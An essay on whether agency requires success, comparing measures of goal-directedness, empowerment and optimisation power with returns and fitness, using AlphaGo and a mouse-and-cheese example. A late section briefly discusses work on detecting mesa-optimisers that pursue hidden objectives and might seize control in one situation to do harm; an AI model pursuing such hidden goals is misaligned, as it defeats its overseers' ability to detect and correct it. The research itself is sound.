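# Must an Agent Succeed to Count as an Agent? Measures of Agency and Measures of Performance

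## Policies, rewards and what it means to call something agentic

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a robot or a program, but not a stone or a puddle. Most accounts add that an agent acts in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how agentic a system is. These measures share a difficulty, because the easiest thing to observe about a goal is whether the system reaches it, yet people and animals often fail at things they are clearly pursuing. Researchers disagree about whether success should count towards agency at all, and about what could count instead.

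In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. DeepMind then trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, entirely on games against itself. After three days of training, the successor won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero*. The older program chose its moves the same way it had against Lee, which suggests it was still trying to win even in the hundredth game. Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, uses a match of this kind to argue that a weak player can aim at winning as much as a strong one does.

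Some people deny that such a program was ever trying to win. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that after training, a chess bot receives no reward for winning, does not seek out further games, and does not react when an opponent makes an illegal move. These are serious objections to saying that the bot has goals, but none of them depends on how often it wins. They apply equally to AlphaGo Zero after its hundred victories, so the score does not settle whether it was trying to win.

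### What a return measures

Describing exactly what the hundred losses measure requires a few terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The environment is whatever the system acts on and perceives. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) specifies it by a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a filter that determines what the system perceives. For a Go program, the environment includes the board, the rules and the opponent.

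A policy is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, that a system takes in each situation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. The word implies nothing about what goes on inside: a table of stored answers and a long calculation can produce the same policy. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions and so says what counts as doing well, for instance +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. The return is the total reward a policy collects in an environment. Where chance plays a part, the useful figure is the expected return, the average over many runs. (Researchers often discount later rewards, so that a point tomorrow adds less than a point today. With a single reward at the end of a single move, discounting makes no difference to any comparison.)

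With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, AlphaGo averaged 0.6 a game against Lee Sedol, winning four games and losing one. Against AlphaGo Zero it lost all hundred games and averaged −1, although only the opponent had changed, not the policy or the reward function. Changing the reward function can also change the result. If a Go school wanted a program that lets its pupils win, and awarded +1 for every loss, the same hundred games against AlphaGo Zero would earn the highest possible return.

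Russell and Subramanian build this dependence into their notation. They write the value of an agent as

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

where f is the agent function, a policy that can respond to everything perceived so far; E is the environment; effects(f, E) is the history of states that results when the two interact; and U is a utility function, which puts a number on that history. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will meet, the value becomes an average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The notation has no term for the value of f alone. The two authors also place U outside both the agent and the environment. It states the designer's problem, and although some agents may contain a representation of it, nothing obliges them to. An environment together with a utility function makes up what they call a task environment.

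Russell and Subramanian place a deadline mainly in the utility function, U, because it changes the value of a late move, though a chess clock naturally seems part of the environment. Much of an apparent failure can therefore lie in U. A program that always finds the best move but takes far too long will find the same moves at the same speed with or without a clock, yet its record is excellent under a standard that ignores time and hopeless under tournament rules.

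The same holds for a fitness function, a score of how well a policy or organism does by a chosen standard in a given environment. In evolutionary computing, a programmer generates many candidate policies, scores each one, and makes the next generation from varied copies of the best. Biological fitness is similar, with survival and reproduction as the standard. The same pale moth does well on pale bark and badly on sooty bark. A return can serve as a fitness function, and for the question of agency the two are alike, because each depends on the policy, the environment and the standard together.

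The source of the standard also matters. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) belongs to a tradition that ties cognition to how living things keep themselves going. It examines whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its criteria of success arise from the system or come from outside. An organism has to maintain itself, so some things go well or badly for it regardless of what an observer thinks. A program that learns from labelled examples gets its criteria wholly from the dataset and the people who labelled it. Planning and control systems are an intermediate case, because they track how far they are from a target as they act, but somebody else sets the target.

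Something can be scored against an outside standard without being an agent. A farmer can grade a river by how much of a field it waters. If a high score does not give the river a goal, it is hard to see why a low score would mean that AlphaGo has none. A low return shows that a policy did badly by U in E. We would need further evidence to conclude that the system was pursuing U and failing, or that it was pursuing nothing.

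### Having a goal, and reaching it

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one: whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, how hard it pursues that goal, and how often it succeeds. A return measures only success, and only for a goal that somebody has already specified.

An agent can put in more effort than another and still do worse. A grandmaster who glances at the board between telephone calls may beat a beginner who thinks for an hour over every move. It can also be unclear what an agent's goal is, even when it clearly has one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a tennis player who may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within a certain time. A comfortable victory is consistent with all three goals. They also distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it, and criticize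 some formal definitions for blurring the two.

Researchers have divided the work along similar lines. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify which goal a system has by looking for the reward function that best explains its observed behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with measuring the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. This approach replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system has a goal with a question of degree.

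### Agency and goal-directedness

Goal-directedness, the extent to which behaviour is organised around a goal, is one component of agency. MacDermott and colleagues call it a key aspect and cite the standard theory in philosophy, which defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. Other writers include more in agency. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating AI systems under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) also lists five elements: perception, intent, a weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint, and feedback. On Ferreira's account, a system that wholly lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is, and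 an observer infers agency from patterns of behaviour over time.

Some definitions of agency don't involve a goal. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three conditions. The current state must not fully determine the action (H(A | S) > 0, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty). The action must affect what happens next. Predicting forwards in time must also differ in difficulty from predicting backwards. A player that always makes the single best move in each position fails the first condition because its entropy is zero, while a clumsy player that varies its moves can satisfy it.

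*Active Inference* (2026) measures agency as a form of control, using empowerment, which reflects how many different observations an agent can reliably bring about, counted in bits. In a simulated maze containing cheese, the agent scores 1 bit before it moves, because it controls two outcomes, and 0 when it is caught in a trap. Once it has seen a cue that reveals where the cheese is, it scores about 1.58 bits, the logarithm of three outcomes, even before it eats anything. In the paper's analysis, if the score also took preferences into account, an agent that loves cheese would always score 0. Ordinary empowerment measures only what an agent could do, so a trapped agent scores 0 even if it wants the cheese as much as a free one does.

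However, one can also doubt that a trap takes away agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that a system may keep its capacity to achieve an outcome even in an environment that prevents it, just as a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends.

Some definitions include success, often without much argument. Lassiter and Bent describe goal-directed behaviour as an ability to form, understand and *achieve* objectives. They also quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, and Anthropic's definition of them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A program that directs its own work but fails at the task fits Anthropic's wording more easily than OpenAI's.

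An agency measure scores the degree to which a system is an agent, rather than how well it performs, and may cover much more than goals. People trying to quantify agency have mostly focused on goal-directedness, probably because a reward function gives them something definite to calculate with.

### The intentional stance

Many of these attempts start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of nature to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it works as its makers intended and follows the program. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. *True Believers* (Dennett,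 1981) holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Anyone may choose to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. The stance must also add predictive power, which it doesn't for a lectern. One can "predict" that a lectern will stay put because it wants to be where it is, but everybody already knew that it would. For imperfect agents, one begins by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires, though the essay leaves the harder cases of irrationality aside. The stance primarily predicts a system's next move, and a player whose moves are predictable in this way may still lose.

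### The mouse and the cheese

In an example from Dennett, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, and everyone knows which way it will go. MacDermott and colleagues use a simpler case, without the cat, to illustrate their score of how well a goal predicts behaviour. A mouse stands at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to the left or to the right with equal chance, and observes where the cheese is. It then moves once, towards the cheese or away from it, and either gets the cheese or does not.

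Let p be the probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese, on whichever side it lies. This number is the mouse's whole policy. Let the reward be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The expected return is then

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an expected return of 1. The table covers three less reliable mice, which make better test cases. A householder might prefer the opposite standard, +1 for missing the cheese and −1 for getting it, and the last column gives the three mice's returns under that standard.

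| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Cheese obtained in ten trials, on average | Expected return, cheese rewarded | Expected return, cheese penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The returns rank the mice, and the householder's standard reverses that ranking. The zero in the middle row has no special meaning either, because if the reward had been 1 for cheese and 0 for none, the same three mice would have scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

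How often each mouse goes towards the cheese doesn't settle which of them is pursuing something. The mouse at 0.8 may want the cheese, or it may simply have a habit of walking towards strong smells. The mouse at 0.5 may be indifferent, or it may be hungry and unable to use what it observes. The mouse at 0.2 goes the wrong way four times in five, which is unlikely to happen by accident. It may be avoiding the cheese exactly as reliably as the mouse at 0.8 approaches it, or it may be trying to reach the cheese and failing because its sense of direction is reversed.

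## Definitions that require success, and the problem of failed goals

Several influential accounts of purpose and optimisation infer a system's goal from where it tends to end up. They have good reasons for this, since anyone can observe and count results, and the same test works on an animal, a torpedo or a program without guesses about what goes on inside. Few people have defended the blunter rule that having a goal requires reaching it. Under that rule, the mouse that moves towards the cheese one time in five would have going without cheese as its goal, because that is how it usually ends up. The rule would exclude the possibility that the mouse wants the cheese but has a faulty sense of direction.

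### Purpose as a final condition

The best-known account of this kind comes from the early years of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to describe purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. They count active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object has reached "a definite correlation" with something else in space or time. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense. A clock has none, even though its maker had one, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun has none either, since its owner can fire it at random.

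Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may interpret" is vague, and they use voluntary action and negative feedback to make it more precise. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose, which they regard as a physiological fact, and the muscles follow. In negative feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog is an awkward case, because the strike ends before new visual information could alter it. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need some. The mouse in the grid is a similar case, because it sees the cheese and then makes a single move.

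The paper's examples suggest that behaviour can have a purpose even if it never reaches its "final condition". Suppose a machine chases a moving light and swings too far. The light now turns it back more strongly, so it swings too far the other way, and its swings keep widening until it misses the light altogether. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, can behave similarly. When a doctor asks such a patient to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets close, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this as a purpose that goes unfulfilled, so they plainly think that the patient has one.

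On a charitable reading, a system's goal is whatever it steers by, and reaching it is just the usual sign that it is the goal. But their own explanation of the swinging machine conflicts with that reading. The machine goes wrong because its feedback has become positive at certain frequencies and adds to the errors. Since they define teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by *negative* feedback from a goal, on a strict reading the machine stops being teleological at about the moment it starts to fail. They also can't appeal to the intentions of whoever built it, because they have already denied that a clock has a purpose, even though its maker had one.

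### Missed goals and missing ones

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every term in the definition. The 1943 paper doesn't define "correlation", and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a great deal of behaviour reaches a final condition. A stray firework, which supplies its own energy, ends in a definite spatial relation to the roof it lands on, but nobody thinks the roof was its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a survey of philosophical accounts of purpose, they continued to hold that a machine's goal belongs to the machine. For example, a weapon might relentlessly hunt down innocent people even if its designer never intended it to.

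The firework suggests that reaching an end point is not enough for purpose. Taylor's rejoinder, also from 1950, brought out that it isn't necessary either, and *Teleology* traces the problem of failed and missing goals back to that rejoinder. Taylor proposed that purposeful behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. This account allows for failure, since people often have unsatisfied desires and false beliefs. But it requires saying which things have desires and beliefs, a question that the cyberneticists had hoped to avoid.

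The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the objection in a 1959 article and a 1963 book. An animal may fail to reach its goal, like Scheffler's dog, which paws at the door of a cave and never gets out. Or the thing it is after may not exist, as when a cat crouches in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. *Teleology* adds the examples of a homing missile that follows a decoy and scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist.

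An absent goal is a bigger problem for the feedback account than a missed one. The missile receives signals from a real target for part of its flight. The cat at an empty mousehole receives no signals from a mouse, so it cannot be adjusting its behaviour to its distance from one. Absent goals are just as much a problem for any definition that requires a system to be able to reach its goal by different routes, because there are no routes to something that doesn't exist.

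In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that the feedback comes from a representation of the target, not from the target itself. If a thermostat's dial stays at 20 degrees all winter while the boiler is broken, the setting still determines what the thermostat is directed towards. But it is hard to explain how a dial represents anything, except to the person reading it. In people, the ability to represent things that don't exist seems to come with having a mind, so Adams's proposal, read literally, is rather close to Taylor's desires and beliefs. Another repair, examined at length in *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024), appeals to what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. Scheffler had also noticed that dropping the requirement of success creates a problem, because the cat's crouch is equally consistent with its waiting for a bird.

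### Correction in place of arrival

Many writers in this tradition put less weight on whether a system reaches its goal than on how it responds to disturbances. *Teleology* reconstructs one such analysis, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Suppose a system S is in a goal state G. A primary variation is a change in one part of S that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. S is directively organised towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S is still in G afterwards, or perhaps tending towards it. For a human body, G might be a temperature of about 37 degrees. Cold would lower it if nothing else changed, but shivering compensates.

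Nagel's definition leaves some room for failure, because a system can tend towards a goal G without reaching it. For example, someone who has fallen into an icy lake shivers hard but cools down anyway. Nagel also treats directive organisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of variations the system can compensate for. The lake is outside the body's range, but the body still counts as directively organised because it can compensate for milder cold.

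This allowance does not cover a system that never succeeds. Nagel and others describe goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. On Tugby's definitions, a system is plastic if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and persistent if it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. In practice, an observer discovers these features by watching the system succeed, which is why the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but systematically misses, generally wounding them instead. Judged by its results, the bird's goal is to wound.

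Systems that few people would think have goals can also correct themselves. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and thinks we can readily see that only the woodpecker is goal-directed. Yet the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom from many starting positions, even if someone pushes it in mid-swing. Nagel responded to this problem by adding the condition that a system's parts must be able to vary independently of one another. The governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that controls the flow of steam, meets this condition because the arms can turn at any speed, whatever the engine is doing, when an engineer disconnects it. The pendulum does not, because the laws of motion prevent the forces on it from varying independently. Alternatively, one could accept that the pendulum is goal-directed to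 a small degree.

Babcock and McShea include such simple cases in *Agency as Internal Control*. In their field theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it. Persistence is its tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is its tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, uses polarised light in the sky to hold its course across stones and grass. A rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though only minimally, with gravity as its field. Because these definitions concern a trajectory, a beetle whose ball is stolen at the last moment was still goal-directed throughout. Field theory therefore accommodates failed goals more easily than an analysis that depends on outcomes.

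Babcock and McShea's definition does not, however, count behavior as goal-directed when there is no field to guide it. Researchers fitted dung beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, and the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. Presumably such a beetle still has whatever drove it to leave, but its wandering is not goal-directed by this definition. Behavior can still be goal-directed when the goal object is absent. If someone took away the cheese and left the smell, the smell could still guide a mouse.

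For Babcock and McShea, agency requires more than goal-directedness. A swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current is goal-directed in their sense, but not as an agent. Someone who swims out to get away from noisy children is an agent, because the swimmer's own wants, which Babcock and McShea think of as large neural fields, direct the muscles. How far either swimmer gets doesn't affect whether they count as an agent.

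These definitions are hard to apply to the mouse in the grid, because a single move leaves no time for correction. Plasticity still applies, since the cheese can be on the left or the right. The mouse at 0.8 usually reaches the cheese in both cases, and the mouse at 0.2 just as reliably reaches the side without it, so on this evidence the mouse at 0.2 is avoiding the cheese.

### Optimisation power

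Similar questions arise about optimisation in AI research. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scoring a process by how small a target it hits. One ranks all the possible outcomes by preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the process reached. Then

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes).

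If 32 of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the share is 1/32 and the score is 5 bits. Halving the share adds one bit.

The measure has two advantages. It can give substantial credit to a process that falls short of the best outcome. Of 1,024 outcomes, the best would be worth 10 bits and the thirty-second best 5. The measure also depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it is unaffected by whether a missed cheese loses a point or earns nothing, a choice that changed the returns of all three mice.

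Ten trials in the grid can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of hits and misses, so the mice are easy to score. Suppose each mouse gets exactly its average number of cheeses.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Cheeses in ten trials | Sequences at least as good, cheese preferred | Bits | Sequences at least as good, cheese unwanted | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 56 | 4.2 | 1,013 | 0.02 |
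| 0.5 | 5 | 638 | 0.7 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,013 | 0.02 | 56 | 4.2 |

The scores rank the mice as their returns did, and the householder's preference reverses the ranking again. The mouse at 0.5 earns 0.7 bits for behaviour no better than a coin toss, because luck earns something on this scale. (With 1,024 outcomes in strict order and no ties, a process that picked one at random would average about 1.4 bits.)

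A skilled Go player can score 0 on this measure when it meets a stronger one. We can treat a match as a string of wins and losses, with all strings weighted equally. AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, and 6 of the 32 possible strings are at least that good, which gives a score of 2.4 bits. It then lost all 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. Every possible string is at least as good as that, so the share is 1 and the score is 0, the same as for a program that resigns every game on its first move. If we also ranked losses by margin, so that losing by three points counted as better than losing by forty, AlphaGo would probably outscore the program that resigns. But its makers trained it to win by any margin, so it would be getting credit for something that wasn't its goal.

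A defender of the measure can fairly reply that it measures how much steering a process achieved on a particular occasion, and that AlphaGo achieved none. A measure that averages over many environments, as universal intelligence does, would give AlphaGo credit for the opponents it could beat. But a score of zero bits is no reason to think that AlphaGo wasn't trying.

### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by a tendency rather than a single outcome. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. One example is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. It converges from many starting guesses, and it recovers if someone changes the current guess halfway through. Another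 example is a building site, if the builders, the materials and the half-finished house are counted as a single system. Flint draws the boundary this widely so that nobody has to decide beforehand which part is the agent and which is the environment.

This definition closely resembles Nagel's analysis, and it too allows for occasional failure. One collapsed wall doesn't show that builders have no tendency to produce houses. Constant failure is harder to accommodate. Suppose the system consists of two Go players and a board. From a wide range of positions, and whatever the weaker player tries, the game moves towards positions in which the stronger player has won. The game is therefore an optimising system whose target is the stronger player's victory, and even the weaker player's best moves are among the disturbances it overcomes. If a beginner replaces the stronger player, the target becomes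 the remaining player's victory, even though that player's policy hasn't changed.

A tighter boundary gives a better answer. AlphaGo chooses each move by a search that settles on a promising candidate, and the search can do this in a lost position as well as in a winning one. So the program contains an optimising system even in its hundredth defeat. But the search converges on a move that the program rates highly, and to conclude that AlphaGo was pursuing a win, we have to know that its ratings estimate the chance of winning. We learn this from how the program works and how its makers trained it, not from the results of the hundred games.

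### Staying alive as the goal

Agency can also be defined in terms of an organism's need to maintain itself, which gives it a standard of success independent of any observer. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions. An agent must be an individual that maintains itself as distinct from its surroundings. It must be the source of some of its interactions with them. And it must regulate those interactions according to norms, which in the basic case come from what it needs to keep existing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a standard example.

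Norms make mistakes possible, so on accounts that require norms, an agent must be the sort of thing that can fail. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, explains how a goal sets a norm. If a cheetah is chasing a gazelle and the gazelle jumps left, the cheetah ought to turn left, because catching the gazelle now requires it. A cheetah that turns right has done the wrong thing by the standard of its own goal. A river that waters too little of a field falls short of the farmer's standard, not its own.

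But it cannot fail at staying alive for long. Suppose that a mouse has no other food and starves after missing the cheese three times in a row. On average, a mouse with a success rate of 0.8 would last about 155 trials, one at 0.5 would last 14, and one at 0.2 would last fewer than 5. A mouse that always went the wrong way would last three, after which no agent would be left to have a goal. Since every organism eventually dies, the goal is better understood as staying alive for now than as living forever. An animal in a hopeless drought is still trying to stay alive until it collapses.

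Narrower goals allow more failure. A cheetah could chase gazelles all its life without catching one and survive on carrion. Survival can also be the wrong standard for what an animal is doing. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet it appears to have done what it was trying to do. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for norms closer to behaviour, in how an animal's sensorimotor schemes, its organised patterns of sensing and moving, depend on one another. Failure then shows up as incoordination. Their main example is the A-not-B error, in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. This is a mistake even though it doesn't threaten the baby's survival.

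Persistence may also not be enough to make something an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. If an observer only has to identify a preferred state, agents will be everywhere. They count Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde among those who make this mistake, which seems a little unfair, since that account requires an agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to norms, and a flame does not. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's own theory, a system is goal-directed when it maintains its organisation in a way that favours its viability, and it becomes an agent when that organisation adjusts its interactions based on possible futures. Because a system can forecast these futures wrongly and still be an agent, this condition leaves more room for failure than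 a requirement to survive does.

### The dispute over biological agency

Other writers doubt that most organisms have goals of their own in any sense that biology needs. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, examine the claim that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this claim could advance experiments, and they think complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

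In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco applies this to goals. Organisms have evolved to achieve certain things by various means, and the goal of a behaviour is the aspect of fitness it serves. DiFrisco argues that the further claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report on their mental states. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work is one of the targets of this criticism, replies that the critics have misunderstood her. She uses "agency" to mean the physical outcome of natural processes, with no conscious desire involved, and thinks its existence is a testable hypothesis.

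Philip Ball gives the example of a hare running from a fox. Genes may make hares cautious, but it is hard to see how they could determine whether this hare darts left or right, and the hare did not have the goal of escaping this fox until the fox appeared. DiFrisco can accept all of this, but regards talk of the hare's decision as a compact way to describe a mechanism that can itself respond to context. The philosopher Samir Okasha adds that "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond flexibly, which biologists have never denied that organisms have. *Goal attributions in biology* sets out the remaining options: statements about an organism's goals may be literally true, an anthropomorphic bias, or a useful way of thinking even if they are false.

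DiFrisco's explanation of goals allows for a fair amount of failure. If selection fixes an animal's goal, some of its ancestors must have achieved that goal, but the animal itself may never do so. A hare too slow to escape any fox still runs in order to escape, because running saved enough earlier hares. Biologists can call a diseased heart defective on the same grounds, but they can't call a wooden spoon defective for not pumping blood.

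But this only moves the requirement of success from the individual to its lineage. It does not apply to a homing missile, which has no ancestors, and it gives little help with the scientists' search for a nonexistent element, which no earlier scientist found. It also ties goals back to fitness, because what the present hare is trying to do depends on how well past hares did in past environments.

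### How much failure each account allows

The table distinguishes three kinds of failure: occasional failure, constant failure at an achievable goal (as with Ehring's bird), and failure that nothing could have prevented (as with the cat at the empty mousehole).

| Account | Fails now and then | Always fails, though success is possible | Cannot succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final condition with feedback | Still purposeful | Purposeful only while negative feedback steers it | Not purposeful if no goal object exists to send signals |
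| Nagel's directive organisation | Still directed | Not directed, if one goes by actual results | Not directed, if one goes by actual results |
| Field theory | Still directed | Still directed if it keeps returning to its course | Still directed while a field guides it |
| Optimisation power | Low score on that occasion | Zero, where failure is the worst outcome | Zero |
| Optimising systems | Still optimising | Not optimising for that target | Not optimising for that target |
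| Staying alive | Still an agent | Dies, unless the failure concerns a lesser goal | An agent until it dies |
| Goals as adaptations | Still has the goal | Still has the goal if enough ancestors succeeded | Still has the goal if enough ancestors succeeded |

The mouse at 0.2 looks as if it is efficiently avoiding the cheese under both optimisation power and Flint's definition. An evolutionary biologist would hesitate to agree, because mice descend from mice that found food. On Taylor's account, the mouse is seeking the cheese if it wants the cheese and believes it is heading the right way. An observer can't infer the mouse's ancestry or beliefs from its ten moves.

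## The argument that a score from one environment measures only fit

AlphaGo scored 2.4 bits against Lee Sedol and 0 bits against its successor, although only the opponent had changed. One might conclude that a measure of agency should leave out the environment, including the opponent. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a measure that grew out of this idea. The paper aims to help detect mesa-optimisers, parts of a trained AI system that pursue objectives of their own. The working notes behind it, *Joar questions*, answer a mentor's questions about how to define agency. They contain roughly the following argument for ignoring the environment.

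1. For any objective, there is some environment in which a system pursuing it looks fully agentic, and another in which it looks inert.
2. The objective is the same in both, so the difference reflects the circumstances and not the objective.
3. A measure of agency must therefore ignore the characteristics of the environment. Otherwise it only measures how well the objective fits the environment.
4. Whether a system reaches its goal depends on the environment, so a definition of agency that required success would only define a fitness function.

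The opening premise is nearly true. A mouse that gets a point for cheese has nothing to do in a cage where cheese covers every square, but a great deal to do if the cheese is behind a row of latches. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an extreme version of the easy cage, an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. But some objectives never require anything that looks like agency. If a mouse gets a point for each squeak and can always squeak, its best policy in every environment is to squeak at every step.

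When the same objective looks agentic in one environment and inert in another, the environments explain the difference. This doesn't show that the objective has an amount of agency that one could describe without mentioning environments. In the same way, sugar in a jar is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, but "soluble" here means that it would dissolve in water. It would not dissolve in petrol. Its solubility depends on what water does to sugar, even when the sugar is nowhere near water.

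The premises therefore don't justify ignoring the environment. They show at most that one environment isn't enough, which is compatible with needing several. The notes also raise the practical concern that a mesa-optimiser with no previous sign of agency might take control in one particular situation and do harm. That is a good reason to examine more situations, since a measure that ignored them all couldn't be used to identify the dangerous one.

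A measure can use the environment without measuring how well the agent fits it. The maze agent's empowerment, for example, depended entirely on its surroundings but was high before the agent had eaten any cheese. Scores of how well a goal predicts a policy also use the environment without counting successes.

The conclusion about success is better supported, mainly because it doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. A success rate is a fitness function whatever one thinks about agency. But a definition can require some success without being a success rate, just as a driving test requires adequate eyesight without being a measure of eyesight. Answering someone who thinks that agents must at least sometimes succeed therefore requires cases like the cat at the empty mousehole, not a point about environments.

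### Averaging over every environment

If one environment is too few, an obvious remedy is to average over many. Legg and Hutter take this about as far as it can go. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal definition, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, whose actions can depend on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment includes its own rewards, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute K exactly, so in practice one can only approximate Υ.

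Under this definition, an intelligent agent can still fail in individual cases. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, because intelligence depends on taking the actions one would expect to lead to success.

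But those actions do have to succeed on average. Legg and Hutter call the sum "expected performance", and it behaves like a performance score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is evidence of narrowness rather than of undirected play. They say the least intelligent agent is one that acts at random, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent that was trying to perform badly could score even lower, although it would have to work out what earns reward in order to avoid it.

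In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) make this precise with the dual of an agent, which acts as the original would if it sought punishments and avoided rewards. On any intelligence measure with a certain symmetry between reward and punishment, the dual's score is the negative of the original's. The dual of a high-scoring agent therefore ranks far below an agent that ignores rewards. An agency measure should presumably give the high-scoring agent and its dual the same score, since their behaviour is equally organised.

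Alexander and colleagues also prove a result that challenges the idea that averaging over many environments measures more than fit. Under some technical conditions, every weighted average of performance over many environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. This environment can be thought of as drawing one of the original environments at random before each run, with the chances set by the weights, and then behaving like that one until the run ends.

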